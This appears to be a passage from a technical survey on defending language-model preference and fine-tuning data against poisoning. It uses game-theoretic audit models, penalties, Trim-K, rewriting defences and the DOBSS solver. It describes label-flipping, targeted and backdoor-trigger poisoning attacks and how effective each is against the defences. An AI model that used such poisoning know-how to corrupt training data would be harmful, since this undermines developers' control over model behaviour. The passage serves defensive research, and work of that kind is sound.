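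### Putting the detection rate into the game

If an audit of target i finds the false labels with probability q(i), the target's effective coverage is

e(i) = c(i) × q(i),

which replaces the audit probability c(i) in both players' payoffs. The same result follows from leaving c(i) alone and changing the defender's payoff for an audited target to

q(i) × D(i, audited) + (1 − q(i)) × D(i, missed),

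with the matching change for the attacker. A game with imperfect audits is therefore an ordinary security game with less favourable payoffs for auditing. The theorem of Korzhyk and colleagues about visible and hidden policies still applies under its original conditions, provided that q(i) is above zero and doesn't depend on what the attacker does.

Imperfect detection can change the policy itself, as the two-batch game shows. An attack on A is still worth 3 to the attacker if it succeeds and an attack on B is worth 1. If the detection rate q is the same for both batches, the attacker is indifferent when

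3 × (1 − q × c) = 1 − q × (1 − c), which gives c = (2 + q) / (4q).

| Detection rate | Audit probability of A | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.28 |
| 80% | 88% | 0.30 |
| 67% | 100% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.70 |

When the detection rate falls below two thirds, the defender does best by always auditing A instead of randomizing, because the attacker still prefers A and time spent on B is wasted. At a detection rate of 50%, this policy loses 0.50, while a defender who wrongly assumed perfect detection and kept auditing A 75% of the time and B 25% would lose 0.625. Improving detection also helps most when it is poor. Ten more percentage points reduce the loss by 0.10 below two thirds, but by only 0.025 above it.

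The defender has to estimate the detection rate from its own data. Reviewers may recognize false labels about code much more easily than false labels about politics, so using one rate for all targets could direct audits to the wrong targets. The defender can estimate a rate for each target by planting known false labels among the real ones, but the estimate applies only to attacks that resemble the planted labels.

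### Why the strictness of a filter should vary

When an attacker shapes data to stay within a known threshold, q(i) depends on the attack. *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ou and Samavi, 2019) models this as a game about a filter that removes every data point beyond some distance from the centre of the data. Points further out do more damage if they survive. A tighter filter stops more of them but also removes more honest data.

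If the attacker and defender each make a fixed choice, they will almost never be in equilibrium. The attacker's best response to a fixed filter is to place the poison right at its edge, and the defender's best response to that is to tighten the filter slightly. An equilibrium exists if the defender chooses the filter's strictness at random. The damage done by a poisoned point at the filter's edge, multiplied by its chance of survival, must then be the same for every strictness the defender uses, so that the attacker gains nothing by preferring one edge over another.

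A small example shows why it helps to randomize between filters. Suppose that a conspicuous attack does 3 units of damage and passes only a lenient filter, while a subtle attack does 1 unit and passes any filter. The strict filter also discards honest data worth half a unit. A defender who is always lenient loses 3, and one who is always strict loses 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, because the attacker switches to the subtle attack. If the defender is strict two thirds of the time, the conspicuous attack does 3 × 1/3 = 1 unit of damage on average, no more than the subtle one. The defender then loses 1 + 2/3 × 0.5, or about 1.33. This mix still deters the conspicuous attack, but it discards only two thirds as much honest data as always being strict.

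Ou and Samavi tested the idea on a dataset of 4,601 emails for training spam filters, with an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data. Choosing at random between removing 5.8% and 15.7% of the points, with nearly equal probability, gave an accuracy of 85.6%. Choosing among three levels gave 86.1%, and more levels added little. Both strategies were more accurate than any fixed level they tried.

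The model assumes that the two sides move at the same time and that one side's gain is the other's loss. The timing assumption matters little, because in such a zero-sum game a defender using an optimal lottery does no worse if the attacker learns its probabilities, as long as the draw stays secret. The model also counts the defender's lost honest data as a gain for the attacker. This is harmless because the loss depends only on the filter, so it doesn't affect which attack is best.

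A more doubtful assumption for preference data is that damage grows with distance from the honest data. The failure of spectral filters on language models suggests that harmful pairs needn't be far from honest ones. The defender also has to know in advance how much damage the poison that passes the filter does at each level of strictness. Randomizing the threshold still seems sensible wherever contributors could learn it, but the spam experiment doesn't show how much a buyer of preference labels would gain by doing so.

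### Separate sources and more votes

Some defences reduce the effect of false labels without identifying them. In the game, they reduce the defender's loss from a missed attack but leave effective coverage unchanged.

The simplest defense is to keep the data for different training stages separate. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among answers from language models trained on poisoned data. Early in training, it seldom chose answers containing the attacker's message, although some were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. The clean model selected such answers too only when most of the answers contained the message. The researchers recommend taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

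This was a simulation, because the language model was never trained further on the clean model's choices. In real training, those choices would probably have kept the message rare from the start. In the PPO experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, poisoning only one of the two datasets had almost no effect, which supports keeping the sources separate. Separation takes little effort, but it fails if one attacker reaches both sources. It also doesn't protect DPO from flipped preference labels, because DPO trains the language model directly on them.

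Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work among many annotators. Their language-model data came from a project with about 330,000 pairs and only 70 annotators, so four malicious annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. Giving each annotator a smaller share limits what an attacker can do, but it also leaves the auditor with fewer labels for judging each person. An annotator who supplies 100 labels, for example, falls short of the 210 needed above.

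They also suggest collecting several labels for each pair and keeping the majority verdict. Suppose honest annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time, independently of each other. An attacker who labels a pair alone decides the verdict. If two honest annotators also label the pair, the attacker gets the wrong verdict only 36% of the time, and with four, 18%. A panel of three honest annotators would still be wrong 10% of the time. Voting therefore removes much of a lone attacker's power, but it costs three or five times as much and works far less well if colluding accounts label the same pair.

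### Removing the labels that could matter most

In Trim-K, the defence for DPO mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues remove the K pairs whose answers differ most in their features. K is the defender's upper limit on the number of flips. A pair's impact score measures how much flipping it could matter, and equals β times the length of the difference in features.

Yang and colleagues split the remaining error in the training gradient into two parts. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score among the pairs that stay. Then

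error from losing honest pairs ≤ (K × δ + S) / N,

error from surviving flips ≤ K × δ / (N − K).

In an example with 1,000 pairs and K = 100, the pairs removed have scores of 0.2 and the rest have scores of at most 0.05. Without a defence, 100 flips could shift the gradient by 0.02. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by less than 0.006, but losing honest pairs may add a shift of up to 0.025. Trimming is therefore worthwhile only if the honest pairs it removes carry little information that the others lack.

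In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 labels from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit votes. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how much each resulting model's choices differed from those of a model trained on the clean labels, so lower numbers are better. The penalty in the table discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

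| Method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. It did worse than no defence against the targeted attack, in which the attacker chose flips that together pushed the model towards a particular goal. The 48,000 pairs it removed included only 42% of the flips, and the other removed pairs were honest. Most of the improvement against this attack came from the penalty, and trimming added about 9% to it.

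The last row shows that a method designed for honest mistakes can make a targeted attack more damaging. The correction assumes that every label has the same independent chance of being wrong. It was the best method when that was true and by far the worst against the targeted attack, where it left the model more than three times as far from the clean one as no defence did.

The case for trimming is even weaker for attacks of a realistic size. With 5% of the labels flipped in smaller samples of three datasets, the methods with a penalty left the model further from the clean one than no defence did. On the Reddit data, the distance was 0.030 with Trim-K and the penalty, 0.018 with trimming alone, and 0.015 with no defence. However, this distance is an average over many prompts, so it could miss a small attack with a narrow aim, such as promoting one answer.

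The defender also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. If K is too small, the guarantee doesn't hold, and if it is too large, the defender discards honest data unnecessarily. When Yang and colleagues trimmed 30% of a clean dataset, the distance rose from zero to 0.018. Giving the high-impact pairs less weight instead of deleting them reduced this to 0.007. The guarantees also assume fixed features. In a preliminary test on a small neural network, trimming with the penalty again did best against the targeted attack, and trimming alone was again worse than no defense.

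### Rewriting the data

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) use a language model to rewrite every training example before training. For each example, they give the model similar examples from a dataset known to be harmless, which steer it towards safe wording. The method treats all examples alike, so it needs no detection rate and doesn't require accusing anyone of poisoning the data.

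Tests of rewriting covered four language models and five kinds of backdoor in fine-tuning data. On average, the trigger produced harmful behaviour 74.6% of the time with no defence and 30.7% after rewriting. Rewriting without the harmless examples gave 40.2%, and the best of the other defences, which screens the model's output as it writes, gave 49.0%. In a separate test without triggers, 2% of the 5,000 training examples were malicious. Training on this data raised one model's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 72%, and rewriting brought it down to 33%. Rewriting made training and answering together take 38.5% longer in a timing test, but it didn't lower average scores on standard benchmarks.

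None of these experiments used preference labels, and rewriting can't repair a flipped label. If the rewriter polishes both answers but keeps the label, the worse answer is still marked as preferred. Rewriting could remove a trigger from a prompt or weaken a message that an attacker had written into injected answers. But it might also change the qualities that made honest annotators prefer one answer, so the defender would have to check that the old labels still fit the new text. For now, rewriting is better suited to the fine-tuning data, where a few dozen corrupted examples were enough to make false preference labels more dangerous.

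## When penalties deter and when they cannot

An audit can find false labels and remove them before training, or it can deter the attacker from submitting any. In the games so far, including the one that Kim and colleagues describe as strategic deterrence, the attacker always attacks something. An attacker who can choose not to attack compares attacking with doing nothing, so the penalty for getting caught becomes important.

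### The deterrence condition

Suppose an undetected attack is worth G to the attacker. If an audit detects it, the attacker loses the gain and pays a penalty L. The attack costs K to prepare in either case. With effective coverage e, the attacker's expected payoff is

(1 − e) × G − e × L − K,

so the attack doesn't pay once

e ≥ (G − K) / (G + L).

Suppose an annotator could gain $20 from false labels and would lose $100 if caught, and K is zero. Effective coverage has to reach 20/120, or one sixth, to deter the attack. If an audit detects the attack half the time, the defender has to audit a third of the work.

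An outsider who would gain $1,000 and lose only $50 is deterred only if coverage reaches 1,000/1,050, or about 95%. With the same detection rate, coverage can't exceed 50% even if the defender audits everything, and the outsider still gains $475 on average. To deter the outsider, the defender would have to raise the penalty to $1,000, make the attack cost $475, or use audits that detect the attack about 95% of the time.

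Deterrence has a sharp threshold. If the defender audits 30% of the annotator's work, an attack is still worth $2 and succeeds 85% of the time. At 34%, an annotator who calculates correctly doesn't attack. Removing labels works gradually, with each extra audit stopping a few more attacks. Auditing everything would halve the outsider's chance of success, even though it wouldn't discourage the attempt.

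The condition assumes that the audit happens before training. If the defender finds the false labels only after releasing the model, the attacker keeps the gain, and the condition becomes e ≥ (G − K) / L. Deterring the annotator then requires 20% coverage instead of 17%, and even perfect audits can't deter the outsider, because the penalty is smaller than the gain.

Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less attractive. Let q be the detection rate and f the chance that an audit condemns honest work. The audit probability has to be at least

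(G − K) / (q × G + (q − f) × L).

If f is 10%, the defender has to audit 40% of the annotator's work instead of 33%, and an honest annotator loses $4 on average. If f is 30%, the defender has to audit 67%.

### What contributors stand to lose

The usual penalties for annotators are lost pay and lost access to work. On Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies, participants receive nothing for a rejected submission, and too many rejections bar them from future studies. Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, threatens in its *Community Guidelines* to remove annotators from tasks or disable their accounts.

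A ban costs an honest worker mainly future earnings, which shrink as a project nears its end, so a ban that deters an annotator in the first week may not deter them in the last. Holding back part of the pay until the audits are finished would keep the penalty from shrinking, but honest annotators would also have to wait for their money.

| Contributor, with K = 0 | Gain | Penalty | Coverage needed | Audits needed if half succeed |
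|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator early in a project | $20 | $100 | 17% | 33% |
| Same annotator, last batch | $20 | $10 | 67% | Impossible |
| Anonymous user | $20 | $0 | 100% | Impossible |
| Outsider | $1,000 | $50 | 95% | Impossible |

A ban is a weak deterrent if the attacker can easily get another account. Outlier forbids workers from holding several accounts or trading them, but AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes accounts offered for $70 and $25. The reporters paid $100 for the first and never received it, so asking prices are weak evidence of what an account really costs. Another contact said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he was still looking for work for his team. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor has to pass identity verification. The people in this market seem to have wanted higher wages, not to poison data, but an attacker could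 use the same market.

A contract claim could raise the penalty much further. ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, quotes a Scale AI clause that makes users cover losses from third-party claims caused by their breach of the terms. This may worry an annotator with savings and a verified name, but it would hardly worry someone working under a stranger's identity. A labelling vendor has more to lose than its workers, so a contract that penalizes the vendor for poisoned batches gives it a reason to check its staff.

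Anonymous users and contributors to public datasets have almost nothing to lose. With L at zero, the required coverage is 1 − K/G, so the defender can deter them only by making attacks more expensive or detection nearly certain. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives some labels less weight instead of punishing anyone. It shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and estimates each user's reliability from their choices. Like known-answer questions, this can miss an attacker who lies on only one topic.

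Most research on paying annotators addresses carelessness, where the gain from cheating is only the effort saved. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a bonus for annotators who do well enough on known-answer questions, so the penalty is a lost bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares such bonuses with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Reducing the company's loss from imperfect monitoring about tenfold takes ten times as many checks with steadily rising pay, but nearly a hundred times as many with a single bonus.

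*Carrot and Stick* (2024) describes a payment scheme that works without known correct answers. It rewards an annotator for agreeing with a colleague who is likely to share their judgement, and penalizes agreement with one who is less likely to. These payments can make careful work worthwhile, but they are small compared with what a promoter might earn from a changed model.

### Letting the defender set the penalty

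Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, add the penalty to the defender's choices. Their main example is a hospital that audits whether employees have looked at patients' records without permission. The hospital commits to audit probabilities and to a fine x. Each unit of the fine costs the hospital an amount a, whether or not it catches anyone, because heavy fines create a fearful workplace. If the attacker chooses target i and the audit probability there is c(i), the payoffs are

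defender: c(i) × D(i, audited) + (1 − c(i)) × D(i, missed) − a × x,

attacker: c(i) × (A(i, audited) − x) + (1 − c(i)) × A(i, missed).

A dummy target that is worth nothing to either side represents the choice not to attack.

A fine can deter both attacks in the earlier game with one reviewer and two batches, where the attacker gains 3 from batch A or 1 from batch B. If audits are perfect and the fine is x, the defender has to audit A with probability 3/(3 + x) and B with probability 1/(1 + x). One reviewer can do this only if the probabilities add up to no more than 1, which requires a fine of at least √3, or about 1.73. At that minimum fine, the reviewer audits A 63% of the time and B 37%, and the defender's expected loss from attacks falls from 0.25 to zero with no extra reviewing. If audits detect only half the attacks, the minimum fine rises to about 5.6.

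A smaller fine makes the defender worse off than no fine. The fine has the most effect on the batch the reviewer audits most, so it pushes the attacker from A towards B. With a fine of 1, the attacker switches to B once A's audit probability exceeds 2/3, instead of 3/4. The defender has to audit A less often to prevent the switch, so the expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The defender should set either no fine or a fine of 1.73, and the larger fine is worthwhile if each unit of the fine costs less than about 0.14.

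This pattern also makes the best policy harder to compute. For any fixed fine, the problem is a set of linear programs, but the result can get worse before it gets better as the fine rises, so a simple search may settle on a fine that isn't the best one. Blocki and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as the defender wants. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors who can each audit only some targets, much as a reviewer may be able to judge code but not medical advice.

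### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an auditor who faces a large population, such as people applying for benefits that depend on their savings. The auditor commits to an audit probability for each possible claim, and the applicants then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, by contrast, the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor.

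A false claim to category k is worth

pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k)

to anyone who makes it, where pay(k) is the payment, p(k) the audit probability and pen(k) the penalty. People whose honest claim would pay less than the best false claim will lie, and people whose honest claim would pay more will tell the truth. The auditor can make every tempting lie worth the same amount u by setting

p(k) = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

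for each category that pays more than u. This equalizing policy resembles the indifference rule for targets. Das and colleagues prove that the auditor can get as close as desired to the best result by checking a limited number of near-equalizing policies, with small adjustments that break the ties between lies. Because audits cost money, the best policy sometimes lets people in the lowest categories lie.

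In one of their examples, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4, so a lie is worth 2 − 4p, and people in the lower group lie if p is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4 they are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium the auditor earns only 0.25. Just above 1/4 everyone is honest and the auditor earns almost 1.875. There is no optimum, because the auditor can always save more by moving p closer to 1/4.

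A fixed audit budget can also allow widespread cheating to sustain itself. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants with these payoffs and the auditor can make 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment and the auditor can check 40% of them, more than enough to keep them honest. If everyone claims the higher payment, the auditor can check only 20%, so liars profit and have no reason to stop. Das and colleagues prove that no policy can rule out this second outcome with a budget of 250 audits or fewer. A buyer with a fixed number of reviewers could face the same problem if many annotators started cheating at once.

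Das and colleagues also let the auditor set audit probabilities after seeing the overall pattern of claims, using a rule announced in advance. If the auditor pays for each audit and has no fixed budget, reacting to the pattern adds nothing as long as penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments and no single applicant can noticeably change the pattern. Reacting lets the auditor eliminate bad equilibria by threatening to audit everyone if the pattern looks wrong, but a fixed policy can do the same by auditing slightly more than the level that makes applicants indifferent.

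This result concerns the pattern across the whole population, so it isn't a reason to avoid checking suspicious accounts more often. An attacker with many accounts can also change that pattern. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) finds that individual histories can matter a great deal. It studies providers who run AI models for others and lose a deposit if caught cheating. In one example, the deposit is too small for any constant audit rate to meet the security target, but a policy that audits more after suspicious behaviour can meet it.

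Exact verification is the hardest assumption to transfer to preference data, because a second opinion can't settle whether a label is false. If audits missed a known share of lies but never condemned honest people, the auditor could account for the misses by reducing the penalties in the model by that share. False accusations are harder to include because they also change the payoff from honesty. Das and colleagues leave noisy verification to future work.

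They also assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so nobody who expects an audit wants to lie. With imperfect detection, an audited attacker loses q × (G + L) on average. The assumption holds for the annotator in the first example, whose average loss if audited is $60 against a gain of $20, but fails for the outsider, whose average loss is $525 against a gain of $1,000.

They also find that a larger penalty can only help the auditor, which contradicts the two-batch example. In their model the auditor collects the penalty, so fewer audits with larger fines bring in the same money and deter the same lies. In the two-batch game, an audit also removes false labels, so fewer audits let more of them through.

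### Annotators who want the model to share their views

Some annotators misreport to make the model reflect their own preferences more strongly. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k annotators who each score answers differently, and a developer who wants the model with the highest average score. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do.

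They show how misreporting can pay with an example of two annotators and two possible answers.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's true score | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second annotator's true score | 1/2 | 0 |
| First annotator's false score | 0 | 3/4 |

If both annotators are honest, *a* wins by 1 to 3/4, but if the first exaggerates their dislike of *a*, then *b* wins by 3/4 to 1/2. The first annotator gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that for one existing method, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in a standard model of training on pooled, anonymous labels, exaggerating always benefits the annotator, and exaggerating more benefits them more.

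Audits are bad at detecting exaggeration. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who scores one answer half a point above another prefers it 62% of the time. An annotator who wants more influence can instead choose it every time. An honest person could have given any one of those labels, so auditing a single label almost never detects the exaggeration, and a penalty has little effect.

The alternative is a strategyproof training method, under which annotators gain nothing by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average score, where k is the number of annotators. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only two kinds of strategyproof rule: those in which one fixed voter always decides and those that always choose between the same two options.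 Both kinds can score badly, because the fixed voter may want what everyone else dislikes and the two options may both be bad for everyone.

The proposed method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's scoring weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. Suppose three annotators give politeness weights of 0, 1 and 5. The median is 1, and the third annotator can't raise it by claiming a weight of 50, whereas the average would rise from 2 to 17. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per annotator.

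Even this weaker guarantee has two drawbacks. The developer wanted the average, and the median can differ from it even when everyone is honest, as in the politeness example. The bound on estimation error also grows with the number of annotators, roughly as k × √(d/n) for k annotators, d features and n labels per annotator. Ignoring constants, with 100 annotators and ten features, reducing this term to 0.1 would require ten million labels from each annotator. The bound may be far too cautious, but real annotators supply nowhere near that many.

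The method also assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features, that each annotator's data are varied enough, and that the developer can adjust the model's features independently. It protects against individual annotators, but an attacker who controls most of the accounts could still move the median. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also gives up strict strategyproofness and instead proves a limit on how much an annotator can gain by misreporting.

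Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, encourage honesty by giving accurate workers more influence. They prove that the median rule keeps making errors at a steady rate because it never gives full credit to the most accurate worker, while the average error under their rule shrinks towards the best worker's. Their rule works only if the correct answer becomes known later. Road sensors can confirm whether a route was congested, but Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check.

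## Computing the audit policy for several kinds of attacker

Some attackers will attack despite any realistic penalty, so the defender still has to divide the audits among the targets. In the two-batch game, there was one attacker, whose payoffs were known, and the defender could find the best policy by making that attacker indifferent between the batches. With more targets, the defender needs a computer to find the best policy. Having several attacker types adds a further difficulty, because a policy that works well against one type may lead another to attack the most damaging target.

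### One attacker type

The defender's payoff changes smoothly with the audit probabilities as long as the attacker stays with one target, and jumps when the attacker switches. The standard way to handle these jumps, which Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006, is to consider each possible response separately. *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2010) adapted this method to security games. For a given target t, the defender looks for the audit probabilities that give it the highest average payoff from an attack on t. The probabilities must stay within the audit budget, and the attacker's average payoff must be at least as high at t as at any other target. The payoffs and limits are weighted sums of the audit probabilities, so this is a linear program and quick to solve. The defender solves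 one program for each target and keeps the policy with the best result. Some programs may have no solution, because no policy would make the attacker choose that target. But the attacker has to choose some target, so the best policy overall must be among the solutions.

The original method has one variable for every set of audits the defender could carry out. With five audits and 50 batches, there are 2,118,760 such sets. The version in Korzhyk and colleagues' 2010 paper has one variable per batch when the audits are interchangeable, so the defender solves 50 programs with 50 variables each.

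### A promoter and a saboteur

Suppose a defender has one audit team, which can cover either public data P or vendor data V in each period, and that audits always find the false labels. Undetected poison costs the defender 3 at P and 6 at V, and detected poison costs nothing. The attacker is either a promoter or a saboteur, with these payoffs:

| Attacker type | Probability | Undetected at P | Undetected at V | Caught |
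|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | 0.6 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Saboteur | 0.4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but a real defender would fill in the same table from experiments and expert estimates. Let p be the probability that the team audits P. Leaving the team idle never helps here, so it audits V with probability 1 − p.

An attack on P succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the promoter's expected payoff from it is 4 × (1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p. An attack on V succeeds when the team is at P, so its expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. The two payoffs are equal when p = 5/8. The promoter attacks P when p is below 5/8 and V when p is above it.

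For the saboteur, an attack on P is worth 1 − p and an attack on V is worth 5p. These are equal when p = 1/6, so the saboteur attacks P when p is below 1/6 and V when p is above it.

Between the two switching points, the promoter attacks P and the saboteur attacks V. The defender's expected loss is then

0.6 × 3 × (1 − p) + 0.4 × 6 × p = 1.8 + 0.6p.

The switching points divide the possible policies into three ranges.

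| Probability of auditing P | Promoter attacks | Saboteur attacks | Expected loss | Lowest loss in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/6 | P | P | 3 − 3p | 2.5, at p = 1/6 |
| 1/6 to 5/8 | P | V | 1.8 + 0.6p | 1.9, at p = 1/6 |
| 5/8 to 1 | V | V | 6p | 3.75, at p = 5/8 |

The best policy is to audit P with probability 1/6 and V with probability 5/6, for an expected loss of 1.9, compared with 2.1 for an even split. Each row of the table corresponds to one linear program. A fourth program, in which the promoter attacks V and the saboteur attacks P, has no solution because p would have to be both above 5/8 and below 1/6.

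V gets five sixths of the audits even though the more likely attacker strikes P, because an audit's value depends on the damage it prevents as well as on how often the attack comes. Moving one percentage point of audit probability from P to V raises the expected loss from the promoter by 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018 and lowers the expected loss from the saboteur by 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024. The defender therefore keeps moving audits to V until the saboteur is about to switch to P. If the saboteur did switch, it would attack where audits are now rare, and the expected loss would jump from 1.9 to at least 2.5. The remaining audits at P deter the saboteur and catch the promoter one time in six.

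The loss of 1.9 again assumes that a tie breaks in the auditor's favour, this time at the saboteur's switching point. Auditing P with probability 0.17 removes the tie and raises the loss only to 1.902, though a small error in the saboteur's payoffs could still undo this.

The team can't deter either attacker. Under any audit policy, the promoter can gain at least 0.875 on average and the saboteur at least 0.83, so both prefer attacking to doing nothing.

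### What the defender loses by not knowing the type

If the defender knew that it faced the promoter, it would audit P with probability 5/8 and lose 1.125. Against a known saboteur, it would audit P with probability 1/6 and lose 1. The average loss, weighted by the probability of each type, would be 1.075, compared with 1.9 when the defender has to use one policy for both. In this example, knowing the attacker's type would reduce the average loss by 0.825, about four times the reduction from replacing an even split with the best policy.

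Averaging the two types into one attacker makes the problem simpler but gives a worse policy. The average attacker gains 2.8 at P or 3.2 at V and loses 0.6 if caught. Against this attacker, the defender does best by auditing P with probability 0.47 and expects to lose 1.58. Against the real promoter and saboteur, the defender loses 2.08 with the same policy.

The earlier result that the defender can use the same policy whether or not the attacker observes it assumed one type of attacker and a single attack. With several types, the best commitment and the equilibrium of simultaneous play generally differ, as Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) note in *Catcher-Evader Games*. For the promoter and the saboteur, the defender's policy is the same in both cases. If neither attacker can see the policy, the defender still audits P with probability 1/6, but the saboteur now attacks P with probability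 1/6 and the expected loss rises to 2.0.

A defender who expects to be unobserved would therefore need a separate calculation. Li and colleagues give an algorithm for simultaneous play that took few steps in their experiments. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether any algorithm can always find an equilibrium for simultaneous play in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size.

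### Why more types make the problem hard

With several attacker types, a response is a list that gives a target for each type. Two types and two targets make four possible lists. Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe (2011) point out in *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* that ten types with five actions each make 9,765,625, and the standard method solves a linear program for every one.

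Li and colleagues prove that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard, even if each type attacks only one target. The large number of combinations wouldn't be enough to show that the problem is hard, since a clever method might skip nearly all of them. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

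Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a security game. The puzzle, called satisfiability, is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds, where a clause is a condition such as "x is true or y is false". The game has two targets for each variable, one standing for "true" and one for "false", and the defender has as many audits as there are variables. The attacker types then enforce the rules of the puzzle:

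- Some types reward the defender for each target that it audits with certainty.
- For each variable, one type does enormous damage if the defender ever audits both of its targets.
- For each clause, one type does enormous damage if the defender sometimes audits every target in the clause.

To reach a certain payoff, the defender has to audit exactly one target in each pair and leave at least one target in every clause unaudited. The unaudited targets then give a solution to the puzzle. A fast method for computing audit policies against any number of attacker types could therefore be used to solve every satisfiability puzzle quickly.

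Finding a nearly optimal policy is also hard. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala prove this in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* for general Stackelberg games with τ follower types and nonnegative leader payoffs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader much more than a fraction 1/τ of the best possible payoff. Picking a type at random and using the best policy against that type alone already guarantees that fraction, which is only a tenth of the optimum when there are ten types.

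These results describe the worst cases, and an audit with few targets can be far easier. In the example above, each attacker type switches between P and V at one point. With 20 types, there would be at most 20 switching points and so at most 21 ranges to check, even though the types' choices can combine in 2^20 (about a million) ways. The expected loss is a straight line within each range, so the defender only has to check the ends of the ranges.

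*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. If the leader has L actions and a single follower has K possible types and A actions, at most on the order of K^L × A^(2L) regions can occur. For a fixed L, this number grows only polynomially with the number of types, so the leader can check every region. But L is in the exponent, so the number can become too large to check when the leader, here the defender, has many actions.

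### DOBSS

Paruchuri and colleagues developed DOBSS, short for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver, which is at the heart of the ARMOR program at Los Angeles airport. It replaces the long series of linear programs with one mixed-integer linear program, in which some of the variables have to be whole numbers. The main variables are:

- x(i), the probability that the defender takes action i, such as auditing P
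- q(k, j), which is 1 if type k attacks target j and 0 otherwise
- a(k), the highest average payoff that type k can get against the policy

Let w(k) be the probability of type k, R(k, i, j) the defender's payoff when it takes action i and type k attacks target j, and C(k, i, j) the attacker's payoff in the same case. The defender wants to

maximize Σ w(k) × R(k, i, j) × x(i) × q(k, j),

where the sum runs over all types, actions and targets. The probabilities x(i) have to add up to 1, and so do the values of q(k, j) for each type, so that every type attacks exactly one target. The remaining constraint makes that target a best response:

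0 ≤ a(k) − Σ x(i) × C(k, i, j) ≤ (1 − q(k, j)) × M.

The sum runs over the defender's actions and gives the average payoff of type k at target j. M is a number larger than any possible difference in payoffs. The left-hand inequality makes a(k) at least as large as the type's payoff at every target. If type k attacks target j, q(k, j) is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so a(k) must equal the payoff at j, which is therefore the highest available. For targets the type doesn't attack, the right-hand side is M and imposes no real limit.

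One obstacle remains, because the objective multiplies two unknowns, x(i) and q(k, j), and a linear program can't do that. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable,

z(k, i, j) = x(i) × q(k, j).

Since q(k, j) is either 0 or 1, z(k, i, j) equals x(i) at the target that type k attacks and is zero at the others. Summing z(k, i, j) over the targets therefore gives x(i). DOBSS requires this sum to be the same for every type, because all the attackers face the same audit policy.

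For the promoter and the saboteur, the solution has x(P) = 1/6 and x(V) = 5/6. The variables q(promoter, P) and q(saboteur, V) are 1, and the other two q variables are 0. The promoter's best payoff, a(promoter), is 3.17, and the saboteur's is 0.83. The objective is −1.9, the negative of the defender's expected loss.

### How DOBSS avoids listing the combinations

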